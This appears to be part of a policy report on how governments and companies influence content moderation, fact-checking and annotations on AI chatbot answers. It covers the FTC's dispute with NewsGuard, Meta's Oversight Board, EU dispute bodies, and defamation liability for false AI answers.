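Conservatives in the United States have long argued that officials used social media companies to suppress constitutionally protected speech. They have considerable evidence of pressure. In 2021 White House staff repeatedly and sometimes angrily pressed Facebook to act against posts that discouraged COVID-19 vaccination. President Biden said in July that platforms were "killing people", and days later an aide said the White House was reviewing the law that shields them from liability.

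Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the federal government. In July 2023 a federal judge ordered much of the government to stop pressing platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order but agreed that some officials had probably coerced platforms or become too closely involved in their decisions.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*, without deciding whether the officials had acted lawfully. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not shown that particular officials had caused particular restrictions on their posts and were likely to cause more. She noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun doing so before some of the contacts at issue. Justice Samuel Alito wrote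 in dissent that one plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, had shown enough to have standing, and he called the officials' conduct blatantly unconstitutional.

The majority was right that a request followed by a restriction does not prove that one caused the other. But its standard is very hard to meet when officials pressure a company to change a general policy. If they persuade it to tighten its rules on vaccine posts, its software may restrict thousands of posts that no official ever saw. Users of AI answers would find the standard even harder to meet, because they would first have to discover that the company had changed anything.

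Mark Zuckerberg gave the complaint some support in an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee. He wrote that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressured Meta to censor COVID-19 content and that this was wrong, but that Meta had made its own decisions. Google told the same committee in September 2025 that officials had pressed it about videos that did not break its rules. Both companies were writing to a Republican-led committee that was investigating them, so their letters may also reflect some political pressure.

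The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, helped lead the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting in 2020 and reported some of them to platforms. By the partnership's own count, platforms labelled 21 percent of the links it reported and removed 13 percent. The partnership's founders had consulted federal cybersecurity officials when they set it up, and critics accused it of censoring on the government's behalf. The researchers replied that they had no power to remove anything.

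House Republicans subpoenaed the observatory's records and activists sued its staff, which cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees. The observatory's founding director left in November 2023. In June 2024, shortly before the Supreme Court's ruling, news outlets reported that Stanford was winding down most of its work on elections and letting staff go. Renée DiResta, whose later writing on Grokipedia and Community Notes appears in earlier sections, was among those who left. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure and said that the founding grants were running out. Both explanations could be true, since subpoenas also make a research centre harder to fund.

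In January 2025, President Trump signed an order forbidding federal officials to restrict Americans' speech. His administration then penalised people whose work it regarded as censorship. Under a visa policy announced in May 2025, consular officers were to scrutinise applicants who had done content-moderation work, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump cannot use immigration law to silence technology researchers*. The policy also exposed fact-checkers and researchers already in the country to detention and deportation. The institute's lawyers helped to challenge it.

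In *CITR v. Rubio* (2026), a federal judge acknowledged that some in the public debate see such work as making the internet safer and others see it as censorship. The judge temporarily blocked the policy in July, finding that it probably discriminated by viewpoint. Fact-checking organisations often hire across borders, so a government can weaken one by threatening a few of its staff with deportation, without mentioning its verdicts.

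### The Federal Trade Commission's case

Advertisers use NewsGuard's scores to decide where to spend money, so a publisher with a low score may lose income as well as readers' trust. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the average automated advertising campaign appears on 44,000 websites, far too many for anyone to inspect. Advertisers therefore pay for "brand safety" services to help keep their advertisements off pages that might embarrass them.

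The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, suspects that the advertising industry used such services to run an illegal boycott. An advertiser may avoid any website it likes, for almost any reason. But if competing agencies agree to avoid the same websites, an excluded publisher cannot turn to another agency, and advertisers lose the benefit of competition between agencies.

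In April 2026 the FTC and eight states brought this case against three of the largest agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. They alleged that from 2018 the agencies colluded with two rivals, Omnicom and IPG, through industry associations to set a common "Brand Safety Floor" instead of competing to offer the best protection at the lowest price. Under the alleged agreement, websites that fell below the floor risked losing advertising from all five agencies. The floor began with uncontroversial categories such as piracy and spam, and the agencies added "misinformation" in June 2022, according to the law firm Proskauer's *FTC Focus Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk*.

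The FTC's *Dentsu Complaint* (2026) quotes a vice president of an agency association as saying that on brand safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". It also quotes an advertising executive who described another industry group as a place where agencies check "their competitive relationships at the door". The complaint names NewsGuard among the most prominent groups that sought to cut off advertising to sites with misinformation, though NewsGuard was not a defendant.

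The agencies agreed to settle when the FTC filed the case, without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested this evidence. A sixth agency, Havas, later accepted a similar order, and the FTC now has orders covering all of what it calls the "Big Six" (FTC press release, 2026). In March, a court had already dismissed a separate lawsuit accusing major advertisers of an illegal boycott, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and 'unlawful collusion' between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. That case concerned advertisers, so its dismissal does not show that the agencies were innocent.

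### NewsGuard's case

On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, a legal order for records similar to a subpoena. Its 31 parts covered documents about ratings, NewsGuard's methods, its finances and the identity of its customers, going back to January 2018, the year NewsGuard began. NewsGuard produced 41,183 pages before it asked the FTC to cancel the demand in January 2026. It sued on 6 February.

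NewsGuard argues that the FTC was punishing it for its opinions of conservative publishers. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. A month later he said NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass. In April 2025 he said a regulator's investigation can be costly for a company even if the regulator loses, and NewsGuard reads this as describing what the FTC then did to it.

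NewsGuard also says it has less than 0.1 percent of the market for brand-safety tools. That would make it an odd target for a competition inquiry, although a small firm can supply the list that large firms use to coordinate. Even so, such a small share makes it harder to explain why the FTC wanted nearly every record the company had.

Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* gives the FTC's answer. The demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding in the same inquiry, and the other recipients included advertising agencies and trade associations that had never rated a news site. Ferguson reasoned that the FTC would therefore have sent NewsGuard a demand regardless of what it had published. He wrote that his remarks expressed concern about illegal boycotts and that officials commonly announce their priorities. FTC staff had also narrowed the demand in January,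 dropping the request for financial records and leaving five of the 31 parts in force.

The FTC's best evidence is its other demands, which show that the inquiry had a purpose besides NewsGuard but do not explain why the demand to NewsGuard was so broad. The procedure was also weak. Ferguson himself wrote the decision rejecting NewsGuard's accusation that he was biased. He also cast the only vote to bring the case against the agencies, because the other commissioner recused himself.

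### The order on Omnicom

The FTC's most important action against NewsGuard may be a merger condition that does not mention it. In June 2025, the FTC approved the advertising group Omnicom's purchase of its rival IPG on condition that the merged company did not direct advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints.

In September, after a public comment period, the FTC expanded its definition of those viewpoints to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and views on adherence to journalistic standards. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, had asked for a change, as had the British channel GB News and a conservative campaign group. In a 14-page comment, Newsmax demanded that the order cover NewsGuard, according to the R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*.

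Ferguson's stated reasons are that the merger would make boycotts easier and that the commenters had found a gap in the draft. The order covers every company that offers such ratings. The FTC issued it after the demand for NewsGuard's records, so it cannot have caused that demand. NewsGuard calls the order a blacklist.

In the later settlement with WPP, the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP from agreeing with other agencies to restrict business with a news publisher. This term follows directly from the collusion case, but the order also bars WPP from relying on lists or ratings based on truthfulness or outside journalistic standards when it decides on its own where to place clients' advertisements. WPP may use such a list only if a client expressly asks for it, and may not offer that list to another client. The order lasts ten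 years.

An advertiser can still ask WPP to use NewsGuard's scores, so "blacklist" is too strong a word. But agencies can no longer make the scores a standard part of their service, and few advertisers are likely to request them without being offered them. WPP must also tell the FTC how often each publisher appears on lists that clients requested for political reasons, which might discourage cautious clients from asking.

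The collusion theory does least to explain the ban on WPP's independent use of ratings. The FTC could reply that if every agency bought the same ratings, they would recreate the common floor without agreeing on one. That is a reasonable concern about a dominant rater, but not about one with less than 0.1 percent of the market.

The change in wording also looks like what Stigler described, since Newsmax had a low score from NewsGuard and asked a regulator for a rule that would hurt NewsGuard. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires that Newsmax caused an appreciable part of the shift. Ferguson had criticised NewsGuard months before Newsmax commented on the order, so he may not have needed persuading.

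### Why Media Matters won and NewsGuard has not

The FTC sent a similar demand in May 2025 to Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media. In November 2023 the group had reported that X was showing major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts, and several companies then stopped advertising there. A judge blocked the FTC's demand in August 2025 and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". The judge relied on Ferguson's ideological remarks, the timing and breadth of the demand, and doubts about the reasons the FTC gave for it.

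In October, a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2-1 in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) not to suspend that injunction. The majority noted that the FTC had not specified in its demand what law Media Matters might have broken, though the FTC could still show that it would have sent the demand anyway. The dissenting judge thought Ferguson's statements were what one should expect from a law enforcement official.

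On 13 April 2026, the judges hearing the FTC's appeal "tore into" its lawyer, according to *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026). Two days later the FTC filed its settlements with the agencies, and the next day it withdrew its demands to Media Matters, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British ratings group. It told the courts that the settlements had resolved the issues behind the demands, but Media Matters suspected that the FTC wanted to avoid losing. The settlements must have taken time to negotiate, so the hearing did not prompt them, but it may have affected the FTC's decision to drop the demands so quickly.

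Media Matters ended its case in May with an agreement that the FTC would never send it a substantially similar demand, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). NewsGuard has no such agreement. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue an injunction in its case because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, the Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports. She left NewsGuard free to ask again, but it appealed.

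Differences between the cases help explain their results. Media Matters could point to a particular article that had angered people close to the administration, while NewsGuard publishes ratings constantly and has not identified a rating that provoked the FTC. NewsGuard's main remaining complaint concerns orders that bind other companies, so to prove harm it has to show which customers it lost because of those orders.

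NewsGuard's evidence of harm has been uneven. At a hearing in February, its lawyer said that complying with the demand had cost more than 30 percent of the company's total revenue, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. In its written complaint, the company made a much smaller claim, putting the loss at nearly 30 percent of the revenue from its brand-safety services. The lawyer also said that several advertising companies had withdrawn and that NewsGuard now reported only on foreign misinformation. By the autumn, however, NewsGuard was publishing research on false claims about the American midterms.

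The question of harm came up again at the appeal court hearing on 6 October, when the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what kind of harm the investigation and merger order had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court did not appear to have ruled by early December.

Both sides could be right, since the agencies may have colluded and Ferguson may also have wanted to punish NewsGuard for its ratings. The public evidence of a political motive is strong, but it is harder to show that the FTC would have acted differently without one. No one has shown that NewsGuard changed its ratings in response. If it had, conservative sites would probably have received higher scores after May 2025 without improving their practices.

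### Setting terms for AI companies

A government that buys AI systems can also influence what they say. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
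- **Ideological neutrality:** models should be nonpartisan, and developers should not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order responded to some real mistakes. In early 2024 Google's image generator depicted America's founders and other historical figures as the wrong race, apparently because Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse. Few people would object to the first principle. The second is harder to apply because the order names only one example of ideological dogma, "diversity, equity and inclusion", which comes from the left. A model that exaggerated the benefits of tax cuts could break the same principle, but a company would reasonably worry less about that.

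Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to obtain basic documents about a model, such as its acceptable use policy and a summary of how it works. It also requires that users have a way to report answers that violate the principles. The order lets companies show that they have disclosed any ideological judgments by publishing system prompts, specifications or test results, and it tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's inner workings where practicable. These written requirements are fairly light. The main sanction is that contracts must make a company pay for removing its model if an agency ends the contract over a violation the company fails to fix.

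The order applies only to federal purchases, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company may find it easier to change the model that everybody uses. It might also remove a caveat that an official could call ideological, such as a note that a crime statistic leaves out unreported offences. No rule would require the company to do this, and users would not see that a caveat had been removed.

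A second order, signed in December 2025, says that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force AI models to produce false results. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides such laws. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the courts would have to accept the FTC's reasoning.

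Annotation might escape this attack more easily than other remedies because it leaves the answer unchanged. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to display a link to official voting information would not alter any truthful output. But the order also targets laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate their freedom of speech, and a company could argue that a compulsory note violates that freedom.

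The FTC's new task is to explain when a state law forces an AI model to alter a truthful answer. To do this, it would have to judge the truth of news reporting, yet its orders on advertising classify such judgments as political or ideological viewpoints when an advertising agency relies on them.

### How pressure on customers changes the notes

Officials can influence an annotator without telling it what to write. Suppose an AI company pays an annotator $40 per note, and each note that contradicts a government minister has a one in 500 chance of leading to an investigation that costs the annotator $500,000 in legal fees. Notes that contradict the opposition carry no such risk, but each note that contradicts a minister costs the annotator an average of $1,000 in legal fees, or 25 times what it earns.

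The annotator could reduce its risk without suppressing anything, by asking for one more source before publishing notes about ministers or by assigning answers about them to its slowest team. Every note it published would still be accurate, and its staff might sincerely see the extra checks as good practice. But it would miss more flags on answers that favour the government.

An annotator's customers have little reason to resist government pressure, because they can usually buy from someone else. An AI company that sells to federal agencies might drop an annotator that officials have criticised, even if it thinks the notes are good, and the annotator's other customers would notice. This is why NewsGuard objected so strongly to handing over its customer list, although the FTC says that requests for such lists are routine in competition inquiries.

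Politicians have already pressed AI companies about NewsGuard without having to dispute any of its scores. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who now chairs the agency that regulates American broadcasting, wrote to the heads of Google's parent company, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, calling NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, later urged Microsoft to renounce its support for NewsGuard and the company's media literacy programme. The committee then announced that Microsoft had disavowed support for the programme.

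American law forbids some such pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, decided a month before *Murthy*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The NRA had alleged that a New York regulator threatened insurers to make them stop doing business with it. But in that case, both the official accused of making the threat and the companies allegedly threatened could be identified. An annotator that loses a contract after an official's hostile speech may never learn why, because the customer has little reason to explain.

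Annotators can reduce the risk by having many small customers instead of a few large ones, since an official cannot easily pressure thousands of subscribers. Annotators and AI companies could also publish a dated log of every approach from an official, including requests they refused. Outsiders could then compare the dates with changes in the notes, which would help with the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. The log would not record notes an annotator decided against before any official contacted them.

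## Oversight boards, appeals and legal liability

A log of officials' requests might show who influenced an annotation, but a person harmed by a false one needs somebody to correct it. She might turn to a company-funded appeals body, a regulator-certified dispute service, or a court, none of which was designed for annotations on AI answers.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta created its Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people post. The Board has 20 members from varied political, cultural and professional backgrounds (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta chose the first four co-chairs, then worked with them to pick the other founding members. The Board has since chosen its own new members, and the trustees who manage its money formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for voting against Meta.

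Users can appeal to the Board once they have lost an appeal within Meta, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of members looks for difficult cases that could affect many other people. A panel then judges each post against Meta's rules and international human rights standards.

Meta must obey its Oversight Board's decision on whether a particular post stays up, unless the law forbids it. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, or advise on broad policy questions if Meta asks. Meta must respond to recommendations within 60 days, as MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* explains, but it may reject them. If a bad rule leads Meta to delete a thousand different posts, the Board can order Meta to restore the one under review but can only recommend that it change the rule.

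The Board decides very few of the cases that people bring. By its own count, it received nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022 and published 12 case decisions, or about one for every 100,000 appeals. It has since worked faster, but Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* put the total at just over 200 decisions in more than five years, some of which took months. The Board also helps some people without ruling on their cases, because Meta reviews the cases the Board shortlists. In 2022, Meta admitted a mistake in nearly two thirds of them. Most people whose appeals the Board passed over did not get this second review.

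An oversight board's small caseload would matter less for notes on recurring claims. If the board ruled that a note about a vaccine's side effects was misleading, the AI company could withdraw it from every answer that carried it. But a board that heard few cases would do little for someone whose complaint concerned only her.

### How many recommendations Meta carries out

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and says that 74 percent are implemented, in progress or, by Meta's account, work the company already does. People often say, as MediaPost does, that Meta implements about three quarters of the Board's recommendations. But some of the advice Meta says it already follows changed nothing, and recommendations can stay "in progress" for a long time.

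Some recommendations had visible results. Meta began labelling AI-made and altered content after the Board criticised its policy on manipulated media, and users now get more information without losing access to the post. By Meta's own account in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company also now tells users more often when it has removed their content because a government reported it as illegal. Over one year, its notification rate rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram.

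An annotator's appeals body should publish separate figures for advice the annotator has carried out, advice it has only promised to follow and advice it was already following. Otherwise the annotator could improve its record by agreeing to all the advice while carrying out very little of it.

### The Board's advice on community notes

Meta did not consult the Board before announcing the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025. That April the Board criticised the way Meta had made the change, along with its looser rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. It said Meta had acted hastily and urged it to examine the effects on human rights. In decisions published at the same time, the Board sided with Meta against its progressive critics by letting it leave up two videos they considered hateful towards transgender people.

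In November 2025 Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it expanded community notes outside the United States. Meta did not ask whether notes worked or whether they should replace fact-checkers, and it gave the Board only high-level figures, in confidence, on how notes were performing in the United States. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* therefore relies mostly on research about X.

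Meta controlled the question, which limited what the Board could conclude. As VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* points out, the Board made no recommendation about whether extending notes abroad was wise. An AI company could limit an advisory board in the same way, by asking it how large a warning should be but never which answers should carry one.

The Board still advised Meta to leave out countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and countries where people have persistent trouble getting online. It said Meta should hold off in repressive countries until it can show that contributors' identities are safe, including from the police. The Board also wanted Meta to give more weight to harm that notes might cause than to harm they might fail to prevent.

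The Board worried that the one divide the bridging formula measures may be unrelated to the divide that causes violence. A technical expert told it that contributors in a politically divided country might rate notes according to whether the post supports a particular football star, in which case the formula would reward agreement between rival fans.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to report every six months on how it was weighing these risks in each country. Meta marked this recommendation "implementing in part" in its *Community Notes PAO* and said it would discuss the form of the reports as the expansion developed. When Meta announced its Latin American tests in September 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) replied that it had not yet received the first report and that the risks it had described were present in some of the countries involved. But it praised Meta for testing before a full launch,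 and Meta could fairly say that the tests will supply some of the evidence the Board wants.

The Board also argued that the success of notes is no reason to end fact-checking, because Meta itself had said that the two serve different purposes.

### Following the money

The Board's budget comes from a trust that Meta set up to avoid directly paying the people who judge it. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has put in, but it can decline to add more.

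Meta committed $130 million to the Oversight Board at its start and $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and had told Board members that it might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Platformer's sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board.

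In April 2026, Engadget reported that Meta had transferred only half of the smaller portion of the money for 2028 while the two sides discussed the Board's future. A Meta spokesperson said the company had already committed to fund the Board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed".

In May, Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, announced a "top-up" in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that would secure the Board's operations through 2028. MediaPost put the amount at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024. The announcement did not extend the funding period, since Meta had already said in April that it would pay through 2028.

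Any attempt by Meta to silence the Board with money has not worked so far. After the top-up, the Board criticised the tests in Latin America. In October, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta had wrongly removed the "No Kings" protest movement's Instagram account before the American midterms and restricted advertising accounts belonging to Brazil's President Lula, who was standing for re-election. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had asked Meta to publish measures of whether its election policies worked, but it said Meta still published counts of its own activity instead.

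This is poor evidence of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because nobody has shown that the Board's decisions shifted in Meta's favour. The cuts may also have had an ordinary business motive, since Meta was spending heavily on AI infrastructure. But a company that dislikes its overseer can weaken it without capturing it, by letting it shrink, sending it fewer questions and following less of its advice. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* argues that clarity about how an institution makes decisions shows that it has avoided capture. Publishing decisions helps outsiders check whether they have shifted, but it would not reveal what Meta's executives said about the next year's budget.

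### The Board and AI companies

The Board could reduce its dependence on Meta by finding other customers, and it has been looking for them among AI companies. Some have privately said they are open to the idea, according to Engadget's source. The Board began talks with Meta about this in the autumn of 2025, because Meta must approve any change to the legal documents that govern the Board's work. As of April 2026, Meta had not said whether it would approve such a change.

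Meta's concern is legitimate, since Board members have received confidential briefings about how its systems work and would be advising its competitors. Strict confidentiality rules might address this, as they do for auditors who serve rival firms. But for now Meta can veto an attempt by the Board, which reviews it, to become more independent.

The Board has meanwhile given AI companies unsolicited advice. In July 2026 it published research suggesting that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is an open letter to the people building AI. The Board needs new sources of money, so it has an interest in persuading them that they need oversight, though it may still be right.

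### Dispute bodies in Europe

Under Article 21 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, any organisation can apply to a national regulator for certification as an out-of-court dispute body. It must show that it is independent of the platforms, has the necessary expertise and does not pay its staff according to who wins. Users choose among the certified bodies. The platform must engage with the chosen body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

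Users pay little or nothing. The platform pays the body's fee if the user wins. If the platform wins, it can recover its costs from the user only if the user acted in bad faith. Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body that opened in 2024, initially charged platforms €95 per case.

In the year to March 2026 the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit. It took 65 days on average to decide a case. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) breaks down the decisions:

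| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre saw the content and overturned the platform's decision | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre saw the content and upheld the platform's decision | 1,193 | 12% |
| Platform did not send the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre says it disagreed with platforms 59 percent of the time, which is correct for cases where it saw the content. Including default decisions would raise the figure to 88 percent. Neither figure measures how often platforms make mistakes, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

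The scheme's main weakness is that a platform can prevent a review by not sending the centre the content. The user then wins by default, but the platform may ignore the decision. Nearly all disputes over suspended accounts ended in default decisions. Platforms also don't consistently tell the centre whether they have carried out its decisions.

Dispute bodies could be biased in either direction. They earn fees from the cases users bring, which gives them a reason to please users. The rules limit this incentive by capping fees at the body's costs. The centre's record on suspended accounts is also somewhat reassuring, because it overturned only 35 percent of the suspensions it could properly review.

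The opposite suspicion is that the centre favours Meta, because the Oversight Board's trust, which holds Meta's money, created it. The centre's decisions in disputes over removed posts give no sign of this, though the cases may have differed. It overturned 55 percent of decisions by Meta's Facebook and 47 percent by Meta's Instagram, compared with 49 percent by TikTok.

The centre's limited remit is a bigger problem for annotations than its possible bias. The centre covers six social media platforms and no chatbots, and it judges whether a platform followed its own rules, not whether a statement is true. Article 21 applies only to online platforms, so it would not cover a chatbot even if the law treated the chatbot as a search engine.

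### Trusted flaggers

The same law lets national regulators appoint organisations as "trusted flaggers". Platforms must handle these organisations' notices of illegal content first, but still decide whether to remove the content. A trusted flagger must have expertise, be independent of the platforms and publish a yearly report on its notices. Regulators can withdraw the status if a flagger sends too many inaccurate notices.

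Germany appointed its first trusted flagger, REspect!, in October 2024, and critics soon accused the government of outsourcing censorship. The regulator had made the accusation easier by announcing that platforms could now quickly remove "hate and fake news", much of which is legal. It later changed the wording to specify illegal content. In December 2025 the United States barred the two leaders of HateAid, another German trusted flagger, from entering the country and accused them of censorship.

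These critics often exaggerate what trusted flaggers can do, but priority for their notices does give flaggers power. A flagger whose notices are all accurate can still be selective about whose posts it reports, so its yearly report should show whose content it examined as well as how many of its notices were correct. Trusted flaggers can do little about misleading AI answers, because most false statements are not illegal.

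### Suing over an AI answer

Courts can order compensation, which neither the Board nor a dispute body can do. To win a defamation case in the United States, a person generally has to show that someone made a false statement of fact about her to somebody else, was at fault in doing so and damaged her reputation. To show fault, a private individual usually has to prove carelessness, while a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

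American law treats a company's own speech differently from speech that it carries for others. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A company loses this protection if it helped create the information, even in part. An AI company's own model writes its chatbot's answers, so the company probably cannot rely on Section 230 for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the court has not ruled on the question.

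Even without that protection, OpenAI won the best-known case. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen the company's warnings about errors and soon realised the claim was untrue. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been careless or that he had suffered any harm.

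The ruling gives AI companies a legal reason to keep the fixed warning that their chatbots can make mistakes. The warning would probably help them less in court if a reader had believed the answer and acted on it.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary in search results had falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result, which would give it the evidence of harm that Walters lacked.

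Other cases have ended without a public ruling on the answer itself. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert, sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine confused him with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name. In 2024 a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration. Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck also left the question of liability open.

In a preliminary order in September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court held xAI responsible for Grok's false statement that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact.

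### Suing over a label

People who sue over fact-checks in the United States have generally lost. The conservative commentator Candace Owens sued Lead Stories and *USA Today* over fact-checks of her posts about COVID-19, saying the fact-checks had cost her income on Facebook. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2021, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2022. That year, a federal court in California dismissed a suit by the journalist John Stossel over labels on two of his videos about climate change. The judge treated labels such as "missing context" as opinions, even though they came from a process called fact-checking.

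The distinction between fact and opinion protects criticism, because courts would otherwise have to decide whether a video really lacked context. But it also rewards vague labels. "Missing context" is hard to prove false, while "the state board suspended her licence in 2021" is easy to check, so an annotator could lose a lawsuit if it were wrong. The specific note is far more useful to readers, but an annotator that followed its lawyers' advice too closely would publish safe labels that explain very little.

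### The doctor and the note

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about Dr Ruth Adler, a surgeon in Ohio, and it correctly replies that she has a clean record. A note beneath the answer says that the state medical board disciplined her in 2021 for prescribing offences. The board had disciplined a different Ruth Adler, and a volunteer who confused the two women wrote the note for a social media platform. Sixty contributors rated it, the platform's formula approved it, and an AI company that uses the platform's notes attached it to the answer.

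Dr Adler may not find out for months. The answers appear in private chats, so she learns of the note only when a patient mentions it, and she has no way of knowing how many others went elsewhere. When she starts to complain, she finds that four parties each did a part of the work:

| Party | What it did | What it can tell her | Her legal position in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note writer | Confused two doctors | Perhaps nothing, since the writer is anonymous | A good claim against someone she cannot name |
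| Raters | Called the note helpful | That they wrote nothing | Almost no claim, because "helpful" is an opinion |
| Platform | Ran the formula and published the note | That contributors decide, not the company | Section 230 probably protects it |
| AI company | Attached the note to its answer | That it displays notes without editing them | Section 230 probably protects it if it only repeated the note |

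Dr Adler could ask a court to make the platform identify the writer. Judges usually want evidence that a claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker, which she has in the medical board's records. But the writer may live abroad or have no money. If the writer was an AI program, she would have to find its operator and show that the operator was careless.

The raters could fix the note themselves if they changed their ratings in time, but on X a note's status locks after two weeks. Dr Adler cannot become a rater until she has been active on the site for six months, and even then she would be one of sixty raters.

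Complaining to the platform or the AI company might work, since either could remove the note in minutes. But neither has much legal reason to hurry, because American courts have generally held that Section 230 protects a company even after someone tells it that a statement is false. Full Fact, which has far more influence than a single surgeon, told the Oversight Board that it had sent several rounds of evidence and detailed suggestions about errors in Google's AI search summaries, and had yet to hear what Google would do about them.

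The case is different if the volunteer wrote an accurate note about the other Ruth Adler, and the AI company's software attached it to an answer about the wrong woman. The patient still reads that Dr Adler was disciplined, though nobody wrote a false sentence. The AI company is the obvious party to blame, but it could argue that it only chose where to display someone else's words. American courts disagree about how far Section 230 protects such choices. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations of other people's videos were TikTok's own speech, while other courts still treat recommendations as protected.

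Dr Adler would have better options in Europe. A company that stores other people's content there can lose its legal protection if it learns that some of it is illegal and does not act promptly, so her complaint would have some force. EU data protection law also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI under that law on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Appeals Centre Europe would help her less because it does not cover chatbots or illegal content. She would have to argue that the note broke the social media platform's own rules.

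The American version of the case has an accountability gap. Dr Adler can write to everyone involved, but each party can truthfully say that another made the decisive mistake, and none has to correct it.

The simplest way to close the gap would be to make the company that displays a note responsible for correcting it. The AI company is the only party that Dr Adler can easily identify, and it can hide the note at once, even though it may not have caused the mistake. It may also be able to alert the patients who saw the note. It could then recover its costs from the platform under their contract, much as a shop refunds a customer and takes up the fault with the manufacturer.

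This rule would also attract complaints from people who dislike accurate notes. The other Ruth Adler would have a strong motive to call the note about her false, and a cautious company might hide it to avoid trouble. The company should therefore ask for evidence, check the medical board's public register and restore the note if the complaint fails. Many notes concern matters that no register can settle, and complaints about those would need an outside reviewer. A fee on every AI company that displays notes could pay for the reviewer, so that no single company could threaten the reviewer's budget.

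## Letting users choose among competing annotators

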